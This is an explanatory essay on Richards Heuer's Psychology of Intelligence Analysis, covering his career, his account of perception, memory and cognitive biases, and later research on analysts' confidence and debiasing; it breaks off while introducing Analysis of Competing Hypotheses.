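# Heuer's Psychology of Intelligence Analysis

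## The book, its author and its account of perception and memory

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is about how people make judgments from incomplete and ambiguous evidence, and how they might make better ones. Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018), a career officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote it for the agency's analysts, who study reports from agents and embassies, reconnaissance photographs and newspapers, then tell policymakers what is probably happening. Much of the book explains academic psychology to them. Its best-known chapter describes Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure for judging several explanations at once against the same evidence.

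### How Heuer came to the subject

Heuer earned a philosophy degree in 1950 at Williams College, where he became interested in what truth is and how anyone can know it. Richard Helms, later director of the CIA, recruited him to the agency in 1951 while Heuer was a graduate student at Berkeley. Heuer worked for the next 24 years in operations, the side of the CIA that runs agents, and spent much of that time abroad.

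A dispute on that side of the agency got Heuer interested in method. Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, had defected and claimed inside knowledge that the Soviet Union played no part in President Kennedy's assassination. His story also bore on whether the Soviets had a mole inside the CIA. From the mid-1960s, officers argued for a decade over whether he was genuine. His case officer, Tennent Bagley, thought the KGB had sent him to deceive, and laid out the evidence in a document nicknamed the "Thousand Pager". Bruce Solie of the Office of Security thought he was a real defector. James Bruce, a CIA analyst who later taught a course on deception with Heuer, recalls in CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer found Bagley's case persuasive, then read Solie's and found it better. This bothered Heuer, who wanted to know how two opposed arguments, both apparently based on evidence, could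 each seem so convincing. He decided that both men had written lawyers' briefs, choosing the evidence that suited their side.

Heuer was also learning social science methods at the time, for a master's degree in international relations. In 1975, fearing that his position in the Nosenko affair would block his promotion in operations, he moved to the analytic side of the agency. He soon headed a unit that developed methods for political analysis, and he retired in 1979. The chapters of the book began as articles he wrote for internal use between 1978 and 1986. Four also ran in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Heuer explains in the preface that he read the psychological literature, picked the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts and put them into plainer language. He expected psychologists to complain of oversimplification. The book therefore depends heavily on other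 people's experiments and on whether their findings apply to intelligence work.

Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher who wrote the introduction, finds three main claims in Heuer's writings:

- The mind is poorly fitted to deal with uncertainty, whether it comes from a complicated situation or from an adversary who is hiding and faking things.
- Knowing about one's own biases does little, by itself, to help.
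- Tools and techniques that push an analyst into more critical thinking can substantially improve the analysis of hard questions.

The chapters on perception and memory mostly support the first claim, though a couple of their experiments bear on the second.

### Mind-sets and cognitive biases

Heuer starts from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. The world is too complex for the mind to handle directly, so people build a simplified model of it and reason sensibly within that model, which may or may not fit the world. Heuer calls this a *mental model* or *mind-set*, meaning the expectations and assumptions through which a person takes in new information. He uses the two terms more or less interchangeably, although a mental model is likely to be more fully worked out. An analyst's mind-set about a country might include beliefs about what its leaders want and how its army behaves when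 a government is in trouble.

Heuer thinks nobody can get rid of mind-sets. Far more information reaches an analyst than anyone could attend to, so some prior idea of what matters and what goes with what has to guide the selection. The "facts of the case" are the small part of the data that somebody has taken as fact and judged relevant. On this view, an analyst who claims to have no preconceptions is ignorant or self-deceived. Objectivity, for Heuer, means making one's basic assumptions and reasoning explicit enough for other people to challenge and for the analyst to examine.

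This standard is easier to apply than the usual one, because a reader can check whether a paper states its assumptions but not whether its author had any. But people can't write down assumptions they don't know they hold, and Heuer himself says that people have no conscious experience of most of what goes on in their minds, and that even the analyst who makes a political judgment may not see the assumptions behind it. This is presumably why he stresses outside challenge from devil's advocates, colleagues in other disciplines and reviewers.

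Mind-sets help analysts finish their work on time while events follow familiar patterns. They become a hindrance when events depart from those patterns, especially for experts, who have the most to unlearn. Heuer reports that some of the agency's specialists on Germany needed prodding from supervisors with more general backgrounds before they accepted the significance of the events leading up to reunification.

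Heuer distinguishes a mind-set from a *cognitive bias*, which he defines as a consistent, predictable error caused by the mind's shortcuts in handling information. The definition excludes errors caused by self-interest, emotion or office politics. His example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, which mostly works because distant things usually look hazier. But this shortcut makes them overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear days. Two people with quite different beliefs about the world will make the same mistake. Heuer compares such biases to optical illusions, which still look right to someone who knows they are wrong. He cautions that experiments on these biases reveal tendencies in groups of people but don't predict how any particular analyst will think.

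### Perception

In the psychology that Heuer draws on, perception is closer to inference, and less like recording, than people tend to think. The senses supply material and the mind interprets it, mostly outside awareness. This leads to his first principle, that people tend to perceive what they expect to perceive. A corollary, which matters more for intelligence work, is that it takes more information, and clearer information, to recognize something unexpected than something expected.

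The evidence is a classic experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who flashed pictures of playing cards on a screen, including doctored cards with red spades and black hearts. People identified the normal cards faster and more accurately. Once they realized that the pack contained red spades, they got better at identifying the doctored cards, but they were never as fast or accurate as with normal ones. Awareness reduced the effect but left much of it in place, which is a fair small-scale illustration of the second claim.

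Heuer adds a more doubtful claim to this principle, that expectation matters more than desire. He says there may be no real tendency toward wishful thinking, because expectation explains the usual evidence for it equally well, and he bases this on a 1976 discussion by the political scientist Robert Jervis. But if both explanations fit the evidence equally well, that is a reason to suspend judgment about the effect of wishes rather than to doubt it. Experimenters can also test directly for *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning that bends toward the conclusion a person would like. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants with lottery outcomes at stake chose among "psychics" who made predictions about them. Some participants preferred psychics who predicted wins, and they ended up with biased beliefs about how often they had won. That preference is hard to explain by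 expectation alone. Still, the bias in this experiment arises when people choose whom to listen to, and Heuer was writing about how they perceive what is already in front of them, so his narrower point could survive. His claim looks too strong as a general statement about analysts, who choose what to read closely and what to skim.

His next principle is that mind-sets form quickly and resist change. He illustrates this with a series of drawings, devised by Gerald Fisher in 1967, in which a man turns into a woman by almost imperceptible steps. A person who sees one of the middle drawings alone is equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who look through the whole series starting with the man keep seeing a man well after someone new to the drawings would see a woman, and people who start with the woman make the opposite mistake. They fit each new drawing to the image they already have.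 Heuer thinks this is why gradual change so often goes unnoticed, and why an analyst new to a country sometimes sees what colleagues who have worked on it for ten years have missed.

In the experiment that matters most for Heuer's argument, Bruner and Mary Potter projected out-of-focus pictures of ordinary things, such as a dog standing on grass or a fire hydrant, slowly brought them into focus, and recorded when people could identify them. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognize it than people who started with a less blurred one. Longer exposure to the blur had the same effect. Heuer's explanation is that people cannot help guessing what they are seeing, and the longer they look, the more they trust the guess. As the picture clears, they fit the new detail to the guess until the mismatch becomes too plain to ignore. Overturning an impression takes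 much more information than forming one.

Analysts work under conditions like those of the people who were first shown the blurriest pictures. They look at a problem early, when the evidence is vaguest, and then receive the rest in small pieces, none of which may be enough on its own to change their minds. The official review of US intelligence performance before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 found much the same problem. Analysts had often worked from the day's reports, compared them hastily with the previous day's, and written items without systematically examining the accumulated evidence. Demand for interpretation peaks within two or three days of an event, before the solid information is in. Once an analyst has committed to a view in writing, both the analyst and the organization have an interest in keeping it. A policymaker who first looks at the problem weeks later may be better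 placed to see it accurately.

Heuer makes that last point on the condition that the results generalize, and they may not. Later in the book he defends his use of laboratory studies by noting that most of the subjects were experts doing realistic versions of their own jobs. That is a good defense of the studies of doctors and stock analysts, but a weak one of the experiments with playing cards and fire hydrants, which didn't test professional expertise. Bruner and Potter's pictures also had one right answer and always came into focus eventually, whereas political evidence may never become clear, sometimes because an adversary is obscuring it. The experiment makes it plausible that the mechanism affects analysts, but doesn't show how large the effect is.

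Heuer suggests that analysts suspend judgment for as long as possible while information is coming in, but customers who want an answer in two days will not allow that. His suggestions to managers seem more realistic. He recommends that they commission papers that re-examine key problems from the ground up, and that they encourage analysts to show their assumptions and say how uncertain they are and why.

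### Memory

What an analyst perceives in a report depends on what the analyst already has in memory, which Heuer describes as three stores. The first holds a sensory image for about a quarter of a second. Short-term memory holds an interpretation of that image for seconds or minutes, and its capacity is so small that people who hear a list of 10 or 20 names can usually repeat only five or six. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but getting information in and out is difficult. Detail is lost at each step, so a person later recalls an interpretation and cannot recover the original.

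Heuer pictures long-term memory as an enormous spider web in which any point connects to any other by some path. A *schema* is a pattern of links in this web so strongly connected that a person can recall them as a unit. New information is easier to remember when it connects to a schema. For example, juice, cereal, milk, toast and coffee are easier to memorize than bread, eggs, salami, soap and corn, because most people already have a schema for breakfast.

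Research on chess shows how much schemata matter to expertise. Players looked at a board with 20 to 25 pieces for five to ten seconds, then tried to reproduce the position. Masters and ordinary players both remembered about six pieces when the experimenters had placed them at random. When the position came from a real game, ordinary players still remembered about six, but masters and grandmasters usually got nearly all of them right. The masters evidently did better because they had stored many patterns from real games and could take in a cluster of pieces as one item, not because they had better memories in general. Heuer thinks master analysts likewise see patterns in the reporting that other people miss, and he cites similar findings about doctors who are good at diagnosis.

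The same links also cause problems. Each time a person thinks about a problem in a certain way, that path strengthens, so information along it comes to mind more easily and other information less easily. Eventually it becomes hard to think about the problem differently. Categories can harden in a similar way. Many Western observers grouped every Communist state into "the Communist bloc", which led many in the United States to play down the split between Stalin and Tito in 1948. A report that an analyst dismissed last year because it didn't fit also doesn't become more memorable when the analyst's view changes, even if the same report would look very important if it arrived today.

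Experienced analysts in training courses often tell their teachers that they spent 20 years building their present mind-set and that it has served them well. Heuer grants that they are often right and that they resemble chess masters in some ways. But the rules of chess don't change, so a chess master's schemas stay useful, while a schema for Soviet politics was useful only for a limited time, and unlearning a schema is harder than learning it. Because people can keep only a few things in working memory at once, Heuer recommends writing down the parts of a problem. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is the most developed form of that advice.

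### Does more information help?

If the trouble lies in how people interpret evidence, collecting more of it may not help much. Heuer's best-known support for this is a study of horse-race betting. Eight experienced handicappers, people who predict races from the horses' records, looked at a list of 88 items of information typical of a past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry or the jockey's record. Each chose the 5 items he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if allowed that many. The experimenters then gave them real data on 40 past races, with the horses and races disguised. For each race, a handicapper ranked the top five horses four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, and said how confident he was.

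The handicappers' average accuracy was the same at every level of information. As they received more, three got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well when they had five items of information, and they were overconfident when they had more. Confidence rose from under 20 percent to over 30 percent, according to Why We Make Mistakes' blog post on the study, *Information Overload* (2009).

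This study of eight horse handicappers is small for the weight placed on it. The psychologist Paul Slovic described it in a talk on investment decisions, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), and Heuer cites an unpublished manuscript. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on an investment blog, reproduces the passage on the handicappers, which shows that the research was still under way at the time of the talk. Slovic called the flat average "somewhat misleading" because it hides the differences among the eight. He also reported, though Heuer does not, that the handicappers often changed their rankings when they judged the same race a second time, and changed them more when they had more information. The extra information may have made their judgments noisier, which would offset any benefit it brought.

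The study's design makes the handicappers' flat accuracy less surprising, but it doesn't explain their rise in confidence. Each handicapper received his five preferred items first, so he considered every later item less useful. If he had good judgment about his craft, item 30 should have added little.

Heuer also cites a study in which Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four installments and asked 25 questions about the person after each one. As they read more, the psychologists became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Other researchers asked stock market analysts to predict the price growth of 50 securities and then to explain how they had weighed the various factors. A statistical formula fitted to an analyst's actual predictions described them better than the analyst's own explanation did, and at least eight studies in different fields had used this approach.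 Experts think they are combining many factors when a few largely determine their judgments. If so, learning a twentieth factor can make them feel better informed without changing their answer much.

Heuer warns against taking these findings at face value, and he limits them by separating four types of new information:

- More detail about factors already in the analysis. This raises confidence and should not be expected to change accuracy.
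- Additional factors. The handicappers got this type, and it usually adds little, because a few factors dominate the judgment.
- A new value for a factor already in the analysis. A handicapper learns that a horse will carry 106 pounds instead of 110, or an analyst learns that a dissident group is stronger than anyone had thought. This improves accuracy if the factor is critical.
- Information about which factors matter most and how they relate. This changes the mental model itself.

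Heuer says most of the information analysts receive is of the first two types. How much the other types help depends on the question. Judging whether an army division is ready for combat follows agreed rules, so better data give a better answer. Predicting where a country's politics are heading has no agreed rules, so the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's model as on the data. He therefore rejects the common picture of intelligence as a mosaic that becomes clear once enough pieces are collected. He says analysts typically form the picture first and then pick the pieces that fit. He would prefer them to work like doctors, who form several hypotheses and order the tests that will distinguish between them.

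The four types of information are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory, because the analyst doesn't know which model is right and so can't tell whether a new factor is a minor addition or a sign that the whole model is wrong. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, praised this chapter in the book's foreword, but he also said that thirty years in the business had inclined him to think there is no such thing as too much information.

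Later research supports part of the claim about confidence. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), one of the studies asked experts on college football to predict games without knowing which teams were playing. Tsai and her colleagues suggest that confidence rises more because people don't allow for their limited ability to use the extra information. Their claim is milder than Heuer's, since accuracy can rise too as long as confidence rises faster. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), however, basketball fans who knew the names of the teams earned less in real betting than fans who didn't, and still believed the names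 had helped them.

Extra information can be useful and still leave people worse off. Foster School of Business' *Betting on Knowledge* describes research by Darren Bernard and colleagues on a speed figure that a US racing paper introduced in the early 1990s. The figure helped predict winners, but everyone at the track had it, so the odds adjusted. Bettors who thought it gave them an edge bet more and lost more. The effect was concentrated at weekends, when casual bettors came, and it faded after about two years. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people judged whether an AI system's answers were correct. Background text helped them decide when to rely on the system, but it also raised their confidence in their wrong judgments, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a scale where 3 was neutral.

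Heuer acknowledged that information can also lower confidence, especially when it is contradictory. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, people who had read half of the material on a question were more confident in their recommendation (0.71) than people who had read all of it (0.65). Those in the first group who then read the other half became less confident.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from work close to Heuer's own field. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions about world events, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. On average the forecasters were 65.4 percent confident and right 63.3 percent of the time. Confidence was 59.0 percent and accuracy 57.0 percent in the first month, compared with 76.4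 and 76.1 percent in the last month of the third year. That comparison is rough because the mix of questions changed over those years, but confidence and accuracy also rose together within single questions as the closing date approached, with a small and steady gap between them.

The forecasters' situation differed somewhat from the handicappers'. A forecaster who follows an election for three months learns how the factors that matter are changing, which is Heuer's third type of information, and the passing of time rules out some outcomes. The forecasters also gave numerical probabilities, saw their scores and, in some groups, took an hour of training. Among those working alone, this cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. The training combined a warning about overconfidence with practice and feedback, so the result doesn't show what a warning alone would do. According to Heuer,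 intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, and when an event they foresaw happens, they usually can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

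## Biases in weighing evidence, inferring causes and estimating probabilities

Heuer devotes four chapters to particular cognitive biases, grouped by the task they interfere with: weighing evidence, inferring causes, estimating probabilities and judging past forecasts.

### Weighing evidence

Heuer argues that concrete, personal information tends to impress people more than statistics do, even when the statistics are better evidence. His example is doctors' response to the US Surgeon General's report linking smoking to cancer. All of them knew the figures, but twenty years later radiologists, who examine lung X-rays every day, smoked the least, and the further a doctor's specialty was from the lungs, the more likely the doctor was to smoke. This is suggestive, but doctors choose their specialties, so the groups may have differed from the start. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne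 Thompson reviewed controlled experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that the vividness of information affects judgment.

A better experiment on missing evidence used a fault tree, a diagram of everything that can go wrong with a system. Experienced mechanics looked at one for a car that won't start, with seven branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. A second group saw a tree without three of the branches. All the failures from those branches belonged in "other problems", but the second group's estimate for that category was higher than the first group's by only half as much as it should have been. Non-mechanics did much worse. Analysts probably find gaps harder to notice than the mechanics did, because intelligence problems don't come with a standard list of parts. Heuer advises them to list what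 they don't know, consider what the answers might be, and ask whether the lack of information is normal or is itself evidence.

Consistent evidence can also mislead. Five reports that agree may all go back to one source, or may describe a small and unusual part of a population. Heuer notes that even psychologists with extensive training in statistics trust small samples too much. He recommends low confidence whenever an analyst has little evidence and can't tell how representative it is, even if the evidence is consistent.

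People tend to accept a doubtful report entirely or reject it entirely. Heuer tries to show the error this causes with an example, but his arithmetic is incomplete. He supposes that a report is 75 percent likely to be true and that, if it is true, some event has a 75 percent chance of happening. He multiplies the two figures and gives the event's probability as 56 percent. That figure is only the lowest possible value, because the event might happen even if the report is false. If it had a 15 percent chance in that case, its total probability would be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 60 percent.

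Impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In one experiment, people tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some of them, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then admitted that this feedback was fake. The participants kept believing it. Heuer tentatively suggests that this was because they had already found reasons for their supposed success or failure. One woman had credited her empathy and her reading of a novelist who killed himself, neither of which depended on the feedback. An analyst who learns that a source was under hostile control can hold on to an impression based on that source more easily than these participants could, because the analyst can doubt the report that discredited the source.

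### Inferring causes

Analysts seldom have many comparable cases to test an explanation on, so they usually work like historians and build a coherent story from the events they have. Heuer thinks this makes them more inclined to attribute events to purpose than to chance. Few of the 64 possible sequences of six coin flips (Heuer says 32) look random, even though all of them can occur by chance. During the Second World War, Londoners saw patterns in the German bombing and used them to decide where to live, but a later analysis found that the hits were distributed almost randomly.

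The same preference for order leads analysts to see a central plan in what another government does, when the cause may be an accident, a misunderstood instruction or a bargain between ministries. They may then interpret an inconsistent policy as duplicity, or one official's remark as a signal from the leadership. The available evidence makes this worse, because proof of confusion tends to come out years later, in memoirs and archives, while analysts can infer a plan right away.

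People also tend to explain others' behavior by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. Heuer suggests that outsiders saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as the act of an expansionist regime, while Soviet leaders would have seen it as a response to the threat of Islamic nationalism on their border. Knowing one side well doesn't necessarily prevent this error. During the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed the Russians.

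Heuer adds that people explain their own behavior almost entirely by circumstances. This part has held up badly. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 studies and found almost no average difference between how people explain their own behavior and other people's. One of Heuer's own examples doesn't fit either. In the peace talks of 1978–79, Egyptians and Israelis each attributed their own willingness to make peace to their peaceful nature and the other side's to outside pressure. Heuer says this isn't simply self-interest, but self-regard seems to explain it at least as well as a shortcut in processing information does.

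Governments overrate their own influence partly because they know much more about their own efforts than about the other pressures on a foreign leader. Heuer thinks this may have contributed to the US failure to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998. The new Indian government had campaigned partly on a promise to acquire nuclear weapons. Most US analysts apparently dismissed this as campaign talk and expected sanctions and diplomacy to dissuade India. Heuer's explanation is plausible, though he offered it after the tests had taken place.

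The last bias in this group, *illusory correlation*, is seeing a relationship that isn't there. Nurses went through 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a certain symptom was related to a certain illness. In one run the cards divided like this:

| | Illness | No illness |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptom** | 25 | 25 |
| **No symptom** | 25 | 25 |

Half the patients with the symptom had the illness, and so did half the patients without it, so the symptom was unrelated to the illness. But 18 of the 19 nurses who saw the patients' cards thought there was at least a weak relationship. More than half of them had considered only the 25 cards with both the symptom and the illness. Among 86 people in several runs of the experiment, nobody understood that the judgment requires four numbers, which are the counts of patients with both the symptom and the illness, only the symptom, only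 the illness, and neither.

Heuer applies the table to the theory that deception is most likely when the stakes are high. Examples such as Pearl Harbor and the Normandy landings come to mind easily. Barton Whaley, a researcher on military deception, had collected 68 strategic operations between 1914 and 1968 that involved surprise or deception. Heuer assumes that all 68 involved deception and adds 35 that didn't, based on a rough estimate by Whaley. By this count, deception occurred in about two-thirds of high-stakes cases. To know whether high stakes matter, an analyst would need the same proportion for low-stakes cases, and nobody has a list of those. If deception is even more common in minor operations, high stakes are no reason for extra suspicion. Heuer concludes only that the famous examples can't establish the theory, not that it is false.

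### Estimating probabilities

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it, which psychologists call the *availability* rule. It usually works because common events are easier to remember, but so are recent, personal and dramatic ones. Heuer suggests that a CIA officer who knew Aldrich Ames, a colleague who turned out to be a traitor, will probably rate the risk of betrayal higher than an officer who has never known a traitor. He also says that working through a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely. This is a problem for some of his own remedies, which ask analysts to work through unlikely hypotheses in detail. The exercise may correct earlier neglect, or it may only make a remote possibility easier to picture.

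*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. In one experiment, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries by adjusting an arbitrary starting figure. Those who started from 10 percent answered 25 percent on average, and those who started from 65 percent answered 45 percent. Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in the book, and a large 2014 project in which 36 groups of participants repeated well-known psychology experiments found strong anchoring effects. An analyst who takes over a predecessor's estimate is in a similar position. Heuer suggests ignoring the old figure and starting again, but says that no experiment shows this works.

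Readers can misunderstand even a good estimate. One analyst wrote, "The cease-fire is holding but could be broken within a week." He meant a 30 percent chance. The colleague who helped him write the article thought the chance was about 80 percent, and they believed they agreed until someone asked them for numbers. In another test, 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the others. Readers can interpret vague words to fit what they already believe, so Heuer recommends adding odds or a percentage range in parentheses.

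Phrases about time cause a similar problem. An event with a 5 percent chance of happening "at this time", meaning this month, may be quite likely within a year. Heuer puts the yearly chance at 60 percent, which is 12 times 5, but if the risk is the same each month, the correct figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

Scenarios seem more likely than they are because detail makes a story more convincing. Suppose a forecast depends on three events, each with a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24 percent. People who roughly average the probabilities will still judge the whole scenario 70 percent likely.

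Heuer's most detailed calculation is about *base rates*, or how common things are in general, apart from the evidence in a particular case. In his example, a fighter attacks a US reconnaissance plane at twilight during the Vietnam War, and the American pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. In tests under similar conditions, the pilot identified Vietnamese and Cambodian fighters correctly 80 percent of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85 percent are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. Heuer asks how likely it is that the attacker was Cambodian.

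A common answer is 80 percent, which ignores the base rate. It helps to imagine 100 such encounters:

- In 85 of them the fighter is Vietnamese. The pilot correctly calls 68 of these Vietnamese and mistakenly calls 17 Cambodian.
- In 15 of them the fighter is Cambodian. The pilot correctly calls 12 of these Cambodian and mistakenly calls 3 Vietnamese.

The pilot therefore reports a Cambodian fighter 17 + 12 = 29 times and is right 12 times, so the probability that the fighter was Cambodian is 12/29, or 41 percent.

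The same result follows from the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. The pilot is four times as likely to say "Cambodian" when the fighter is Cambodian (80 percent) as when it is Vietnamese (20 percent). Before the report, the odds that the fighter was Cambodian were 15 to 85. Multiplying by four gives 60 to 85. The report therefore raises the probability from 15 to 41 percent (60/145), but Vietnamese fighters are so common that the attacker was still probably one of them.

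In Heuer's second version of the problem, the two countries have equal numbers of fighters, but Vietnamese planes are responsible for 85 percent of attacks. People do use this figure, and typically answer about 50 percent. Heuer says the two versions are mathematically the same and that people respond better to the second because it suggests a cause. However, they are the same only if both countries' planes were equally likely to attack in the first version, an assumption missing from the problem. People who give less weight to the figure in the first version may have noticed that it describes planes rather than attackers, although that wouldn't justify ignoring it.

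Heuer admits that he neglects base rates himself. He almost never finishes a project in the time he expects, yet he keeps basing his estimates on the details of the new project instead of on how long past projects took. The book took twice as long as he had anticipated.

### Hindsight

Once people know what happened, they have trouble remembering how uncertain they were. In 1972, 119 people estimated the probability of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards they tried to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 percent of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The bias was weaker after two weeks, and weaker for events they believed hadn't happened.

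Hindsight affects readers and investigators too. People who saw the answers to factual questions overestimated how much they would have known without them, which suggests that policymakers underestimate what they learn from intelligence reports. In another experiment, people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and judged the likelihood of four outcomes from the account alone. Those who hadn't heard the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had heard that the British won. Heuer concludes that analysts' judgments are worse than analysts think but better than their critics think. He suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable, but he has no experimental evidence that this helps.

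### Do the findings apply to analysts?

Heuer defends the laboratory evidence by saying that most of the subjects were experts. This applies to the mechanics and nurses but not to the hindsight studies, whose participants were students. Otherwise he relies on less formal evidence. CIA analysts in his classes recognized the biases, and he successfully repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers. He also asked a few analysts to recall old numerical forecasts, and says the results tended to support his view but weren't clear-cut.

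A much larger test seems to count against a simple version of his view. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to these forecasts in internal versions of their reports. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, was good. When they erred, they were usually underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, but adding them back with middling values made the results only slightly worse. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration with underconfidence,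 and found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' success.

Other officials have done far worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners about international affairs. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time. Using words instead of numbers didn't help, since 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They also tended to favor whichever claim they were shown. When Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and asked others about the opposite statement, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100.

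Friedman's officials gave quick individual answers on many subjects, whereas the Canadian analysts were specialists writing for demanding readers, and their managers reviewed the forecasts. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability may explain the analysts' caution. If so, professionals have much the same faulty intuitions as everyone else, and ordinary review can correct at least some of the resulting overconfidence. But one Canadian unit may not be typical. Friedman reports that US estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved later. He also describes the 99 US forecasts in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) as poorly calibrated overall, overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

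All these studies measure confidence and accuracy. None of them tests whether analysts see a central plan behind uncoordinated events, a mistake that even a well-calibrated analyst could make.

### Does knowing about a bias help?

Heuer has some evidence for his comparison with optical illusions. In the hindsight experiments, the researchers told one group about the bias and asked its members to compensate for it, but they couldn't. He reports similar findings for anchoring.

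Overconfidence seems easier to correct. Friedman had a random subset of his officials spend about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. He measured accuracy by the average squared gap between forecast and truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.250. The officials who read the warning scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The warning helped, but they would still have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Overconfidence may also be a special case, because people can reduce it by moving all their numbers toward 50 percent without rethinking any question, but that adjustment cannot help an analyst determine whether a foreign government had a plan.

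The most ambitious attempt to train people out of other biases came from Sirius, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them, and the game added practice and personal feedback. The biases in the first experiment included the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character, and those in the second included anchoring. The game reduced bias scores by 46 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second. Two to three months later, the reductions were 35 and 24 percent. The video reduced scores less, by about 19 and 26 percent immediately and 20 and 19 percent later.

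The people who watched the video remained more biased than those who played the game, even though they scored higher on a test of recognizing the biases (69 points out of 100 against 59 in the first experiment). This supports a moderate version of Heuer's claim, that knowledge helps but practice with feedback usually helps more. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of the participants didn't complete the follow-up.

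It is harder to show that training changes decisions when nobody is thinking about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, gave the game to business students either before or after a seemingly unrelated class exercise, which asked them to decide whether to enter a car race despite a risk of engine failure. Data spread over two graphs showed that failure was almost certain in that day's cold weather. Of the students who already trained, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the others. The students' schedules, not random assignment, determined who trained first, but the difference remained when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who played within a few days of the exercise. As PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out, this is a single field experiment, and most of the trained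 students still made the wrong choice.

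## How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's method for avoiding *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing all the candidates. An analyst who satisfices starts with the explanation that looks most likely, sorts the reports by whether they support it, and accepts it if they fit reasonably well. A careful analyst also looks briefly at the alternatives. Heuer believes most intelligence analysis is done roughly this way, though he bases this on his own experience and conversations with analysts.

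### Satisficing and confirmation bias

A favorite hypothesis affects which information an analyst notices, and the analyst may never consider the right answer. Satisficing also encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes.

Heuer's evidence for this bias is an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who showed people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule. They could propose as many sequences as they liked, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. Someone who guessed "ascending even numbers" might try 8-10-14 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was any three ascending numbers, so only a sequence that didn't match the guess, such as 3-5-9, could reveal the mistake. Only 6 of 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had found the rule, and none of 51 were when another researcher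 repeated the task.

Wason's experiment doesn't quite show that people avoid being proved wrong, because trying examples that ought to fit a guess can also refute it, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If Wason's rule had been "numbers that go up by two", 8-10-14 would have failed, and the guess about even numbers would have failed with it. The strategy works badly in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the guesses people make after seeing 2-4-6. Heuer argues more convincingly that intelligence problems often resemble this task, because most of the evidence fits several explanations. For example, many of the standard warning signs of an attack also fit a bluff meant to apply diplomatic pressure.

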